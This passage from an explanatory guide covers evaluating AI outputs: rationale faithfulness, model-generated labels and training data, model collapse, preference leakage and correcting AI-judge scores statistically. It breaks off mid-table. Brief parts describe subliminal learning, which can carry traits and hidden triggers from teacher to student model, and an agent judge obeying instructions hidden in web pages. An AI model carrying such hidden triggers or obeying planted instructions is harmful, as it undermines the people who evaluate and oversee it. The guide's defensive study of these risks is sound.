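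Accurate reasoning did not always lead to the correct label. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted only 33.2% of the true definitions. In 62% of the wrong rejections that people reviewed, it criticized the definition accurately but applied too strict a standard. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the true definitions. If about 80% of those answers also had good explanations, it got both the label and the explanation right on about 60% of true definitions, compared with 33% for GPT-5.2. An evaluator who looked only at the explanations of correct answers would have preferred GPT-5.2, even though Claude Opus 4.6 did better on this part of the task.

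Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tried to measure faithfulness instead. They gave six models 150 questions from a medical exam dataset and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer. It averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that correct answers often come from shortcuts that the model justifies afterwards.

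The score's definition could produce much of this difference. Several pieces of evidence often support a correct answer, so removing any one of them may not change it. A wrong answer may be a guess that changes after almost any edit. In line with this, scores were lower when a model gave the same answer more consistently across repeated runs.

The study's own figures show how unstable some answers were. The researchers also had an LLM reword each question without changing its clinical content:

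| Model | Answer changed after removal of a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposed reason. Rewording alters more of the text, so it isn't a perfect control, but the result suggests that many of the answer changes after a deletion were noise.

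In the paper's worked example, which concerns a newborn with a heart defect, three of five cited concepts pass the test. But two of them, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are diagnoses that don't appear in the case description, so it is also unclear what the researchers removed. The study shows that a single cited concept is often unnecessary for an answer, but it is weak evidence that correct answers have less faithful reasons than incorrect ones.

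### The joint score

The joint score combines the checks that a verdict, its evidence and its rationale each have to pass:

Joint score = (claims with a correct verdict, sufficient evidence and a valid rationale) / (all claims)

For the invented fact-checker, reviewers find valid rationales in 552 of the 736 cases that had a correct verdict and sufficient evidence.

| Requirement | Claims that pass | Share of all claims |
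|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 920 | 92.0% |
| Correct verdict and sufficient evidence | 736 | 73.6% |
| Correct verdict, sufficient evidence and valid rationale | 552 | 55.2% |

The system has an accuracy of 92% but a joint score of 55.2%. The joint score depends on how strictly the reviewers define validity. Here, they fail a rationale for a single false step. Suppose 46 of the 184 failed rationales failed only because of one false remark that the verdict doesn't need, such as a claim that Arden's library is the busiest in the region. If reviewers ignored such remarks, the joint score would rise to 64.4%. A publisher that prints the rationales should use the stricter rule.

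The Arden run passes all three checks even though its rationale is unfaithful. Adding a deletion test to the joint score would catch the problem, but it would also fail faithful rationales whenever the evidence was redundant. It's better to report faithfulness separately for a random sample.

### When only the verdict matters

A team that needs only correct verdicts can reasonably skip scoring the rationale if nobody uses it. For example, if the fact-checker only sorts claims into a queue for human checkers who never see its reasons, precision and recall measure most of what the team needs. The confusion between Arden and Ardenville could still cause errors on other claims, but the team can look for those by testing more claims about places with similar names.

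Validity matters once people act on the rationale. If a newspaper prints it, a false step is a published error even when the verdict is correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* gives education, debugging and tool-using agents as other cases in which a bad step can do harm despite a correct final answer. Faithfulness may not matter to the newspaper's readers, as long as they learn a correct reason for believing that Arden has a library, even if the model relied on a different one.

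Whether a rationale reflects how the system reached its verdict matters to people who use rationales to decide how far to trust the system. An editor who sees a town's official page cited several times may assume that the system gives priority to official sources, and stop checking similar verdicts. Bolla and colleagues worry that clinicians could make this kind of mistake, but no clinicians took part in their study. Teams can test the risk with their own users. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a test in which both people and LLMs predict a model's answers with and without its explanations.

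## Scoring generated labels and training data

A reviewer can judge a rationale one claim at a time. That isn't enough for output that other models learn from, because its faults may appear only in a total, in the trained model or in a later test. Such output comes in three forms:

- labels for existing text, such as the fact-checker's verdicts on newly collected claims
- new training examples, such as an invented claim with a passage and a label
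- new test questions with reference answers

Developers often judge generated labels, training examples and test questions by held-out F1, a score on cases they kept out of training. This score can look good even when any of the three is poor. Labels can match the gold labels in most cases but err mainly in one direction, which distorts any count based on them. Bad training examples may barely lower the score when developers mix them with good ones. Test questions that are too easy raise every system's score.

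### Labels that train a smaller model

When the fact-checker labels claims for a smaller model, it acts as the teacher and the smaller model is the student. Suppose the student gives the same label as its teacher on 95% of the 1,000 test claims, and the teacher is right on 92%. The student's own accuracy depends on where the 50 disagreements fall. With two labels, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right, and one that disagrees with a right label is wrong. If x of the 50 disagreements concern claims that the teacher got wrong, then

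Student's correct labels = 920 − (50 − x) + x = 870 + 2x

The student's accuracy is therefore between 87% (x = 0) and 97% (x = 50). If the disagreements were unrelated to the teacher's errors, about 4 of the 50 would be on items the teacher got wrong, and the student's accuracy would be 87.8%.

A student model can agree with its teacher more often than another student does and still be less accurate. If the teacher mislabels 80 of 1,000 examples, a student that copies every label will be 92% accurate. A student that corrects those 80 errors and copies the rest will agree with the teacher only 92% of the time but be 100% accurate.

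The evaluator can determine the student's accuracy by having people label only the 50 disputed claims. If the student is right on 20 of them, its accuracy is 91%, provided the teacher's 92% holds for the same 1,000 claims.

### Counts based on model labels

Sometimes labels are used to estimate a figure, such as the share of false claims on a website, rather than to train a model. Suppose a fact-checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 5% of 10,000 claims are false, it flags 400 of the 500 false claims and 475 of the 9,500 true ones. That makes 875 flagged claims, so it reports the share of false claims as 8.75% instead of 5%.

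The same error rates give different results at other base rates:

| True share of false claims | Share the system reports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.75% | 94.25% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 92% |
| 40% | 35% | 89% |

On the original test set, where 20% of claims are false, the number of false claims missed equals the number of true claims labelled false, so the total count of false claims is correct and the test does not reveal that the count is wrong at other rates. When only 5% of claims are false, accuracy is higher than in the test, but the count is 75% too high. A doubling from 5% to 10% would look like a rise of about 43%. An evaluator who has measured both error rates can correct the count. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises related methods that use a small set of human labels to correct statistical analyses.

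Models also differ in the direction of their errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) points out that a lenient labeller makes an online community look safer than it is, while one that assigns neutral labels too often makes public opinion look less polarised. A research team that changes models halfway through a project could reverse its conclusion without changing its analysis. The paper recommends judging a labeller by how well its labels estimate the quantity the team is studying, even if the chosen model has a slightly lower average F1.

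### Research conclusions drawn from model labels

Labelling errors distort a comparison most when they are more common in one group than in the other. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than an older drug, using 10,000 patient records. They set the true effect, a logistic regression coefficient, to 1.0 and estimated it from the labels of three simulated labellers.

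| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate labellers gave worse estimates, one making the drug look too safe and the other too dangerous. However, the third labeller's estimate was only slightly further from the truth than the first's. The simulation shows that high accuracy doesn't rule out a large bias, but it can't show how often large biases occur, because Yang and Wang chose the error rates.

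They also re-analysed real studies, including a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools, in which trained people had scored the pupils' essays. The programme's effect on writing about social studies was 0.44 with the human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with scores from eight LLMs. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some models reproduced the finding that news reports tend to credit officials with good economic news, while labels from others suggested that reports tend to blame officials for bad news.

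Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels generated by a model lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant effect where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels did, or showed an effect in the opposite direction.

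The error rate, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Labels assigned at random gave 53%. On one task, a model and prompt with a weighted F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, so it can stay high when a model does badly on a rare class that matters to the hypothesis. High agreement among the human labellers didn't predict fewer wrong conclusions either.

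These percentages need careful interpretation because a result just above the significance threshold with human labels and just below it with model labels counts as a wrong conclusion, even though the two estimates may be nearly the same. Errors were most common near the threshold but remained common far from it, so borderline cases don't explain all of them. The percentages also depend on treating the human labels as correct, and the models tested, of which GPT-4o was among the best, are well behind today's.

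One of the paper's remedies is to use fewer labels from better sources. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false findings was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when researchers used model labels without correction. This comparison makes the small sample look better than it is, because a sample that size often can't detect any effect. Even random labels produced false findings only 8% of the time, but they missed 93% of real effects. Stronger evidence comes from using 1,000 human labels alone, which reduced the overall error rate to about 20%. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also cut false findings, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than uncorrected combinations did.

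Researchers can also get the answer they want by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination that Baumann and colleagues tried produced a statistically significant result. They advise researchers to choose their combinations in advance and report every result.

### Testing the data itself

Evaluators can test generated data in two ways. An intrinsic test examines the data directly. An extrinsic, or downstream, test trains a model on the data and scores that model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, organise the intrinsic tests into a framework called the LLM Data Auditor. For text, the most relevant properties are these:

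| Property | What it means | One way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The text is well formed and follows the required format | Count examples with missing fields, broken text or bad grammar |
| Fidelity | The text keeps its intended meaning and resembles real data | Have people label examples without seeing the intended label |
| Diversity | The examples differ from one another | Measure repeated phrases and similar meanings |
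| Faithfulness | The source supports the text | Find the share of sentences that the source supports |
| Provenance | The origin of each example is known | Check its lineage record |
| Benchmark overlap | Training examples resemble test items | Search the training data for each test item |

"Validity" and "faithfulness" have different meanings here from those they have for rationales. For example, a valid claim can still have the wrong label.

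Diversity needs a score for the whole set, because no single example is diverse. One measure is Distinct-N:

Distinct-N = (different sequences of N words) / (all sequences of N words)

The sentences "Arden has a library" and "Arden has a school" contain six two-word sequences, of which four are different, so Distinct-2 is 4/6, or 0.67. Evaluators should compare sets of the same size, since larger sets repeat more phrases. They also need a measure of meaning, such as the average similarity between pairs of examples, because a generator can produce many wordings of the same claim.

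To measure overlap between training data and a benchmark, an evaluator can report the share of test items whose similarity to at least one training example exceeds a set threshold. If the training data is secret, the evaluator can hide one answer option in a multiple-choice question and prompt the trained model to fill it in. A model that often reproduces the exact wording was probably trained on the test questions.

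Zhang and colleagues audited eight representative works on text data. Only two explicitly evaluated faithfulness, and both were methods for checking or correcting text, not general data generators. One evaluated benchmark overlap, and none explicitly evaluated validity. The researchers chose the works to cover different types of method and warn that the results don't estimate how common each test is in the field.

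The gap may also be smaller than the audit suggests. The audit uses the same mark for "not reported" and "not applicable", and three of the eight works are collections of filtered web text, which often have no separate source to check the text against. The gap is real for the works that generate statements from sources, because a downstream F1 doesn't distinguish supported statements from invented ones.

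### Training a model on the data

For the downstream test, developers train the same model on real data alone, on generated data alone and on a mixture, then score all three versions on the same real test cases. An experiment in *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (Monfared, Flek and Karimi, 2026) shows that leaving out the version trained only on generated data can hide that the data is very poor.

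Their hardest task was to find everything a customer review comments on and the sentiment towards each item. In "The food was lousy", the answer is "food, negative". An LLM wrote new reviews to fit given answers. In one version it used a single prompt, and in the other a second agent checked each review and rejected those that didn't fit. The researchers then trained a small model, T5-Base, and averaged its F1 over four datasets:

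| Training data | With the checking agent | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews only | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Generated reviews only | 0.392 | 0.313 |
| Equal amounts of both | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| Twice as many generated as real | 0.783 | 0.769 |

On their own, the generated reviews gave half the F1 of real reviews, which a developer who saw only the mixture's 0.796 would miss. In an intrinsic test on one of the datasets, another fine-tuned model judged that only 34% of the checked reviews and 18% of the unchecked ones matched their intended answers on this task, which may help explain the gap. That model makes mistakes, so the true shares may be higher. The generated reviews were also plainer than real ones, with less sarcasm and fewer vague references.

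The checking agent helped on both the intrinsic and downstream tests. But training on a mixture of real and generated data improved on real data alone by less than one point, and a second student model did slightly worse with the mixture (0.803 against 0.808).

Generated examples can also fail to beat cheaper methods. In *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection*, Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to decide whether a tweet supports a false claim, opposes it or does neither. They started with 5,000 real pairs of claims and tweets, then added 20,000 artificial ones. Each macro-F1 score is the average of five training runs.

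Training on real tweets alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.773. Adding tweets written by GPT-4o raised it to 0.793, and translating the real tweets into another language and back to create extra examples raised it almost as much, to 0.789. Adding tweets written by GPT-3.5 lowered it to 0.692. With other amounts of real data, the gains from LLM-written tweets were inconsistent, and simpler methods such as back-translation often did better.

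The researchers attribute part of this to the models' safety training. GPT-3.5 refused 18.7% of requests and GPT-4o refused 3.8%. Models also sometimes wrote the opposite of what the researchers asked for. When they asked GPT-4o four times for a tweet claiming that garlic soup cures COVID-19, one of the four debunked the idea. That tweet would have entered the training data labelled "supports", an error that blind relabelling would catch.

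But safety training can't be the whole explanation. Inserting punctuation at random into real tweets, which involves no LLM, also lowered macro-F1, to 0.722. The study covers one topic and models from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show that newer generators would fail. Its results still illustrate why a fair test should compare generated data with both a simpler alternative and a baseline with no added data.

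### Model-written test questions

Unlike training data, a test set is used to measure how good a system is or to find the best of several systems. Model-written questions may be enough to identify the best system without being enough to measure how good it is.

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared rankings of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They used two public datasets and two collections of company documents, each with about 100 human questions and 100 that GPT-4o wrote. To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's tau:

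τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. In the first experiment, four systems used the same LLM but retrieved different amounts of text. The rankings mostly agreed, with an average tau of 0.84 on one word-matching score and 0.67 on two other measures of answer quality. In the second experiment, the systems used the same retriever but different LLMs. Agreement was often low, and tau was negative for some measures.

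The averages are rough because four systems make only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. The human benchmark also isn't fully independent of models, because experts created the reference answers for the company documents by editing a model's answers. Still, the contrast makes sense. Every system did better on the generated questions, which were more specific than the human ones, and GPT-4o may have written questions and reference answers that suit its own style. Such a bias matters more when the systems use different LLMs.

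*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in search. It used 51 human queries and 31 model-written ones, with relevance labels from both people and GPT-4. In a regression that adjusted for features of the systems and queries, using GPT-4's labels instead of human ones raised NDCG, a 0-to-1 score for placing relevant passages near the top, by about 0.21. GPT-based systems gained a further 0.03 on MAP, another ranking score, but had no clear advantage on NDCG. The order of the systems changed less than their scores.

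*SHELF* (2026) cites a study by Gill and colleagues in which model-written versions of two reading tests followed the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the originals. It also cites work by Majurski and Matuszek showing that tests generated from real documents can reproduce the rankings from human-written tests.

Generated questions would be a reasonable way to decide whether the hypothetical fact-checker should retrieve five passages or ten. But they would be a poor basis for reporting its accuracy or for choosing between two LLMs when one of them wrote the questions.

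### Lost diversity over generations

A dataset can harm the models trained on it even if every label is correct. One such harm is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose the variety of the original data. Suppose one claim in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and a model generates 1,000 claims in the same proportions. The chance that none concerns the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and checking the labels would not reveal the omission. If the next model trains only on those claims, it may never produce one about the disease, and neither may later models trained on its output.

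*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable under an extreme condition, when each model trains only on the previous model's output. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) contrasts its own experiments, which trained models on mixtures for one to three rounds, with those by Shumailov and colleagues, which ran for five to ten generations without outside data. Performance held up in the mixture experiments when 10% to 20% of the data was synthetic.

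Researchers disagree about how well real data protects against model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes studies in which developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it, and in some of these the error levels off. Other researchers argue that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data, or that accumulating data only delays it. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports that a small share of synthetic data did significant damage in some settings, while in others mixing prevented collapse or synthetic data even helped. The results depend on the share of real data, the number of rounds and how carefully developers filter the output, so they don't establish a single safe percentage.

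The fact-checker's developers face little risk while they label real claims once, because the claims keep their natural variety. The risk grows if they also generate the claims and use each student model as the teacher for the next round. They should then compare the generated claims with real ones after every round, checking diversity and the share of rare topics.

### Preference leakage

Scores can also be biased when the model that generates the training data is related to the AI judge that later scores the student, the model trained on that data. The student may pick up the generator's style, and the judge may give that style higher scores. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this problem preference leakage in their paper *Preference Leakage*.

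GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate student model was trained on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students by comparing their answers in pairs. The leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 40% of those judged by Gemini, the average is 50% and the excess is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The score for a pair of models averages this excess over their two students.

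With Mistral 7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the generator:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The leakage score was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, even when each teacher judged its own student. Those judges may still have been unfair, because the score compares two judges, and a preference they share would cancel out.

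Leakage also depended on the training method. Li and colleagues measured 23.6% when students learned to imitate the generator's answers, but 5.2% when the generator only chose between pairs of answers. Mixing in human-written data lowered leakage roughly in proportion to the share of synthetic data it replaced, but there was no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared. Rewriting the students' answers to remove stylistic habits cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

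Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing. So for the fact-checker's student, an AI judge's ratings of its rationales are a greater concern than its "true" or "false" labels, which people can compare with gold labels. Using a judge from an unrelated model family lowers the risk, and a human-rated sample can show whether any bias remains.

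### Traits passed on through harmless data

A teacher can also pass on a trait that has nothing to do with the data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. Have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
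3. Train a student on the requests and responses.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

A student model trained on lists of numbers written by a teacher model that favours cats sometimes names cats as its own favourite animal, even after researchers remove every response that contains anything but numbers. Checking the examples one by one would not reveal a fault, because each is a correctly formatted list of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model. The effect depends largely on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different things. The paper also cites evidence that abilities and hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour can spread this way.

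It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied mainly two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. LoRA reduces the computing needed for training by leaving the model's original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They didn't see it in Llama 3.1.

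The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given before a user's question. With one add-on size, a Qwen student model whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to transmit behaviour.

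Their evidence is convincing for the small models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. When Nief and colleagues tried other add-on sizes, they found the effect with more animals than the original study reported. Because the training data consisted of number lists, the results don't show how much of a trait a set of "true" and "false" labels could carry.

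Developers can lower the risk by building the student on a different base model from the teacher's. To look for unwanted traits, they can ask the student questions unrelated to fact-checking and compare its answers with those of a student trained on human labels. They should run this test with both the system prompt used in training and the one used in deployment, because a trait that is obvious with one prompt may be very hard to detect with the other.

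## Checking an AI judge before relying on its scores

To find the 552 valid rationales in the worked example, people had to read all 736 that came with a correct verdict and sufficient evidence. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 61 hours, and the developers would have to repeat the work after every change to a prompt or model. Many teams instead use an AI judge, a language model (such as the Reddit auditor) that grades another system's output.

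*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general case for using a language model as a judge. Human grading is slow and expensive, and graders disagree. Fixed rules such as word matching are cheap but handle open-ended text badly. A language model can follow written criteria and grade large numbers of outputs quickly, and on many open-ended tasks its grades are close to those people give.

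The evaluator still has to check whether their task is one of those. If a judge passed 598 of the 736 rationales, the joint score would be 59.8% instead of 55.2%, and nothing in the judge's output would reveal the error.

### What the judge returns

In single-answer grading, the judge receives one output and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict. In pairwise grading, it receives two outputs for the same input and picks the better one or declares a tie. In rubric grading, it gives a separate score for each of several written criteria, such as "every factual step matches a cited passage", and a formula combines the scores. Evaluators can use a rubric with one output or two.

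The joint score needs single-answer grading. A pairwise judge can show that one rationale is better than another, but both may be invalid.

Judges that score one response at a time on a scale can be inconsistent and often give tied scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open-weight judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating for a response only 70% to 80% of the time. Scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the better of two responses higher in 50.1% of cases and tied the two in 42.5%.

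Evaluators can make tied scores rare by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the result is 4.4. This average is the same on every run. Pairwise grading also reduces ties, but some judges favour whichever answer comes first, so evaluators should run every pair in both orders.

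### Judges that gather their own evidence

Most judges read a fixed set of inputs. For the Arden claim, these would be the claim, the verdict, the rationale and the stored passages. A judge can use these to check whether the town's page supports the statement that Arden has a library, but not whether the page is out of date.

A judge that gathers its own evidence could search for a closure notice, run code or inspect a file before it decides. You et al. call this "Agent-as-a-Judge". Their definition requires at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies a specific point or reassesses a judgment in light of another check, so asking five models for an overall score and taking a vote doesn't count.

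AI judges that do extra work, such as using tools, don't reliably grade better than judges that only reason about what they are given. You et al. compared five judges of the first kind with three of the second. On RM-Bench, a set of paired responses that differ in subtle errors, the tool-using TIR-Judge scored 83.7% and the best reasoning-only judge 73.9%, but the other four judges that do extra work scored below all three reasoning-only judges. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, the best reasoning-only judge scored 67.7% and TIR-Judge 66.7%. The judges use different underlying models, and fixed pairs of responses seldom require outside evidence, so these results are weak evidence of how the two kinds would compare on tasks such as checking whether an agent really changed a file.

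Each added step can also fail. The judge may check the wrong statement, retrieve weak evidence or follow instructions hidden in a web page. Every search also adds cost and delay. Because web pages change, the evaluator has to restrict the judge's searches to what was available at the time of the run.

### Measuring the judge's errors

The procedure is the same for both kinds of judge:

1. Fix the judge's model version, prompt, rubric and tools. A change to any of them calls for a new measurement.
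2. Draw a random sample of outputs from the target task, separate from the outputs that the judge will score.
3. Have people grade the sample without seeing the judge's grades.
4. Run the judge on the same sample and count its two kinds of error.
5. Run the judge on the remaining outputs, correct its score, and report an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-graded sample.

Suppose the developers collect another 160 rationales that the fact-checker wrote for similar claims, again with a correct verdict and sufficient evidence.

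| | People: valid | People: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 114 | 16 |
| Judge: fail | 6 | 24 |

Sensitivity is the share of valid rationales that the judge passes, 114/120 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of invalid rationales that it fails, 24/40 = 0.60. The judge agrees with people on 138 of the 160 rationales, or 86%, even though it passes two in five of the invalid ones. A judge that passed every rationale would agree with people on 75%, because 120 of the 160 are valid.

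Even sensitivity and specificity are averages over different kinds of error. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one type of error in one of two answers and asked seven judges to pick the better one. Most judges exceeded 90% accuracy on most conditions. On 245 hard items, each of which at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, 89.7%, but it scored only 59.2% when the flawed answer left out a necessary qualification. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11 points higher on these omissions. A fact-checker's rationales can mislead by leaving things out, so its developers should count the omissions a judge misses separately from the false statements it misses.

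Checking whether a model agrees with itself can't replace the human sample. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce outputs with a given property and then judge whether the outputs had it. In a clinical test, the models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across ten models in one field. A plausible reason is that a model with a wrong idea of a concept can apply that idea consistently when it writes and when it grades.

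### Correcting the score

The judge passes two groups of rationales: valid ones, at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and invalid ones, at a rate of 1 − specificity. So

Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

Observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

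True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge passed 598 of 736 rationales, an observed rate of 0.8125. The corrected rate is (0.8125 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.4125 / 0.55 = 0.75, or 552 rationales, the same number that human readers passed when they read all 736.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. As with the fact-checker's counts of false claims, the error depends on the true rate. This judge's score is too high when the true rate is below about 89% and too low when it is above. If a team improved its system from 75% to 95% valid rationales, the judge's score would rise only from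 81% to 92%.

The interval has to allow for chance in both samples. With n outputs scored by the judge, m₁ valid and m₀ invalid outputs in the human-graded sample, θ for the corrected rate and p for the observed rate, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of θ. In the example that is 0.75 ± 0.10, or about 478 to 626 valid rationales, which gives a joint score between 48% and 63%. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for modest samples, which barely change the result here. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 0.81 ± 0.03, which looks much more precise but excludes the right answer.

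The largest term in the variance comes from the 40 invalid rationales, because the judge's specificity is uncertain and so few rationales are available to estimate it. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for choosing the mix, the sample would have about 63 invalid and 97 valid rationales. That would narrow the margin only from 0.101 to 0.096, and people would have to grade extra rationales to find enough invalid ones.

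### When the correction fails

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes valid and invalid outputs equally often. In the example, J is 0.55, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 1.8 points in the corrected rate. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, J would be 0.10 and the same error would become 10 points. When J is 0, the correction is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists better-than-random judging among the method's assumptions.

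A large human sample can partly make up for a low J, but not for error rates that change between the sample and the outputs the judge scores. Suppose the developers switch to a new model whose bad rationales are more fluent, so the judge catches only 40% of them instead of 60%. If 75% of the rationales are still valid, the judge passes 86.25%. Correcting with the old specificity gives 84%, so the share of valid rationales appears to have risen by nine points when it hasn't changed.

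Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which this reversed the result. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Estimate of Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
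|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Sharing the error rates made the estimate worse than no correction, and the interval did not reflect this error. Measuring the rates separately avoided the false confidence, but J was so close to zero that the interval was too wide to be useful.

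Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between them, with intervals. This check would have given clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the two models were practically tied (a true difference of 0.3 points). The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. The check can fail partly because two systems can have the same J but quite different sensitivity and specificity. It is safer to have humans grade a sample of each system's outputs, although this reduces the labour the judge saves.

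### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same human-graded sample in a different way. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average overstatement on the sample:

Estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

In the example, the judge passed 130 of the 160 sampled rationales and people passed 120, so the judge overstated the pass rate by 6.25 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's pass rate of 81.25% gives 75%, as before.

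A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

Estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value, about 0.56 here, depends on how informative the judge is and on the sizes of the two sets.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method and prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction. Their formulas give these margins for the worked example:

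| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
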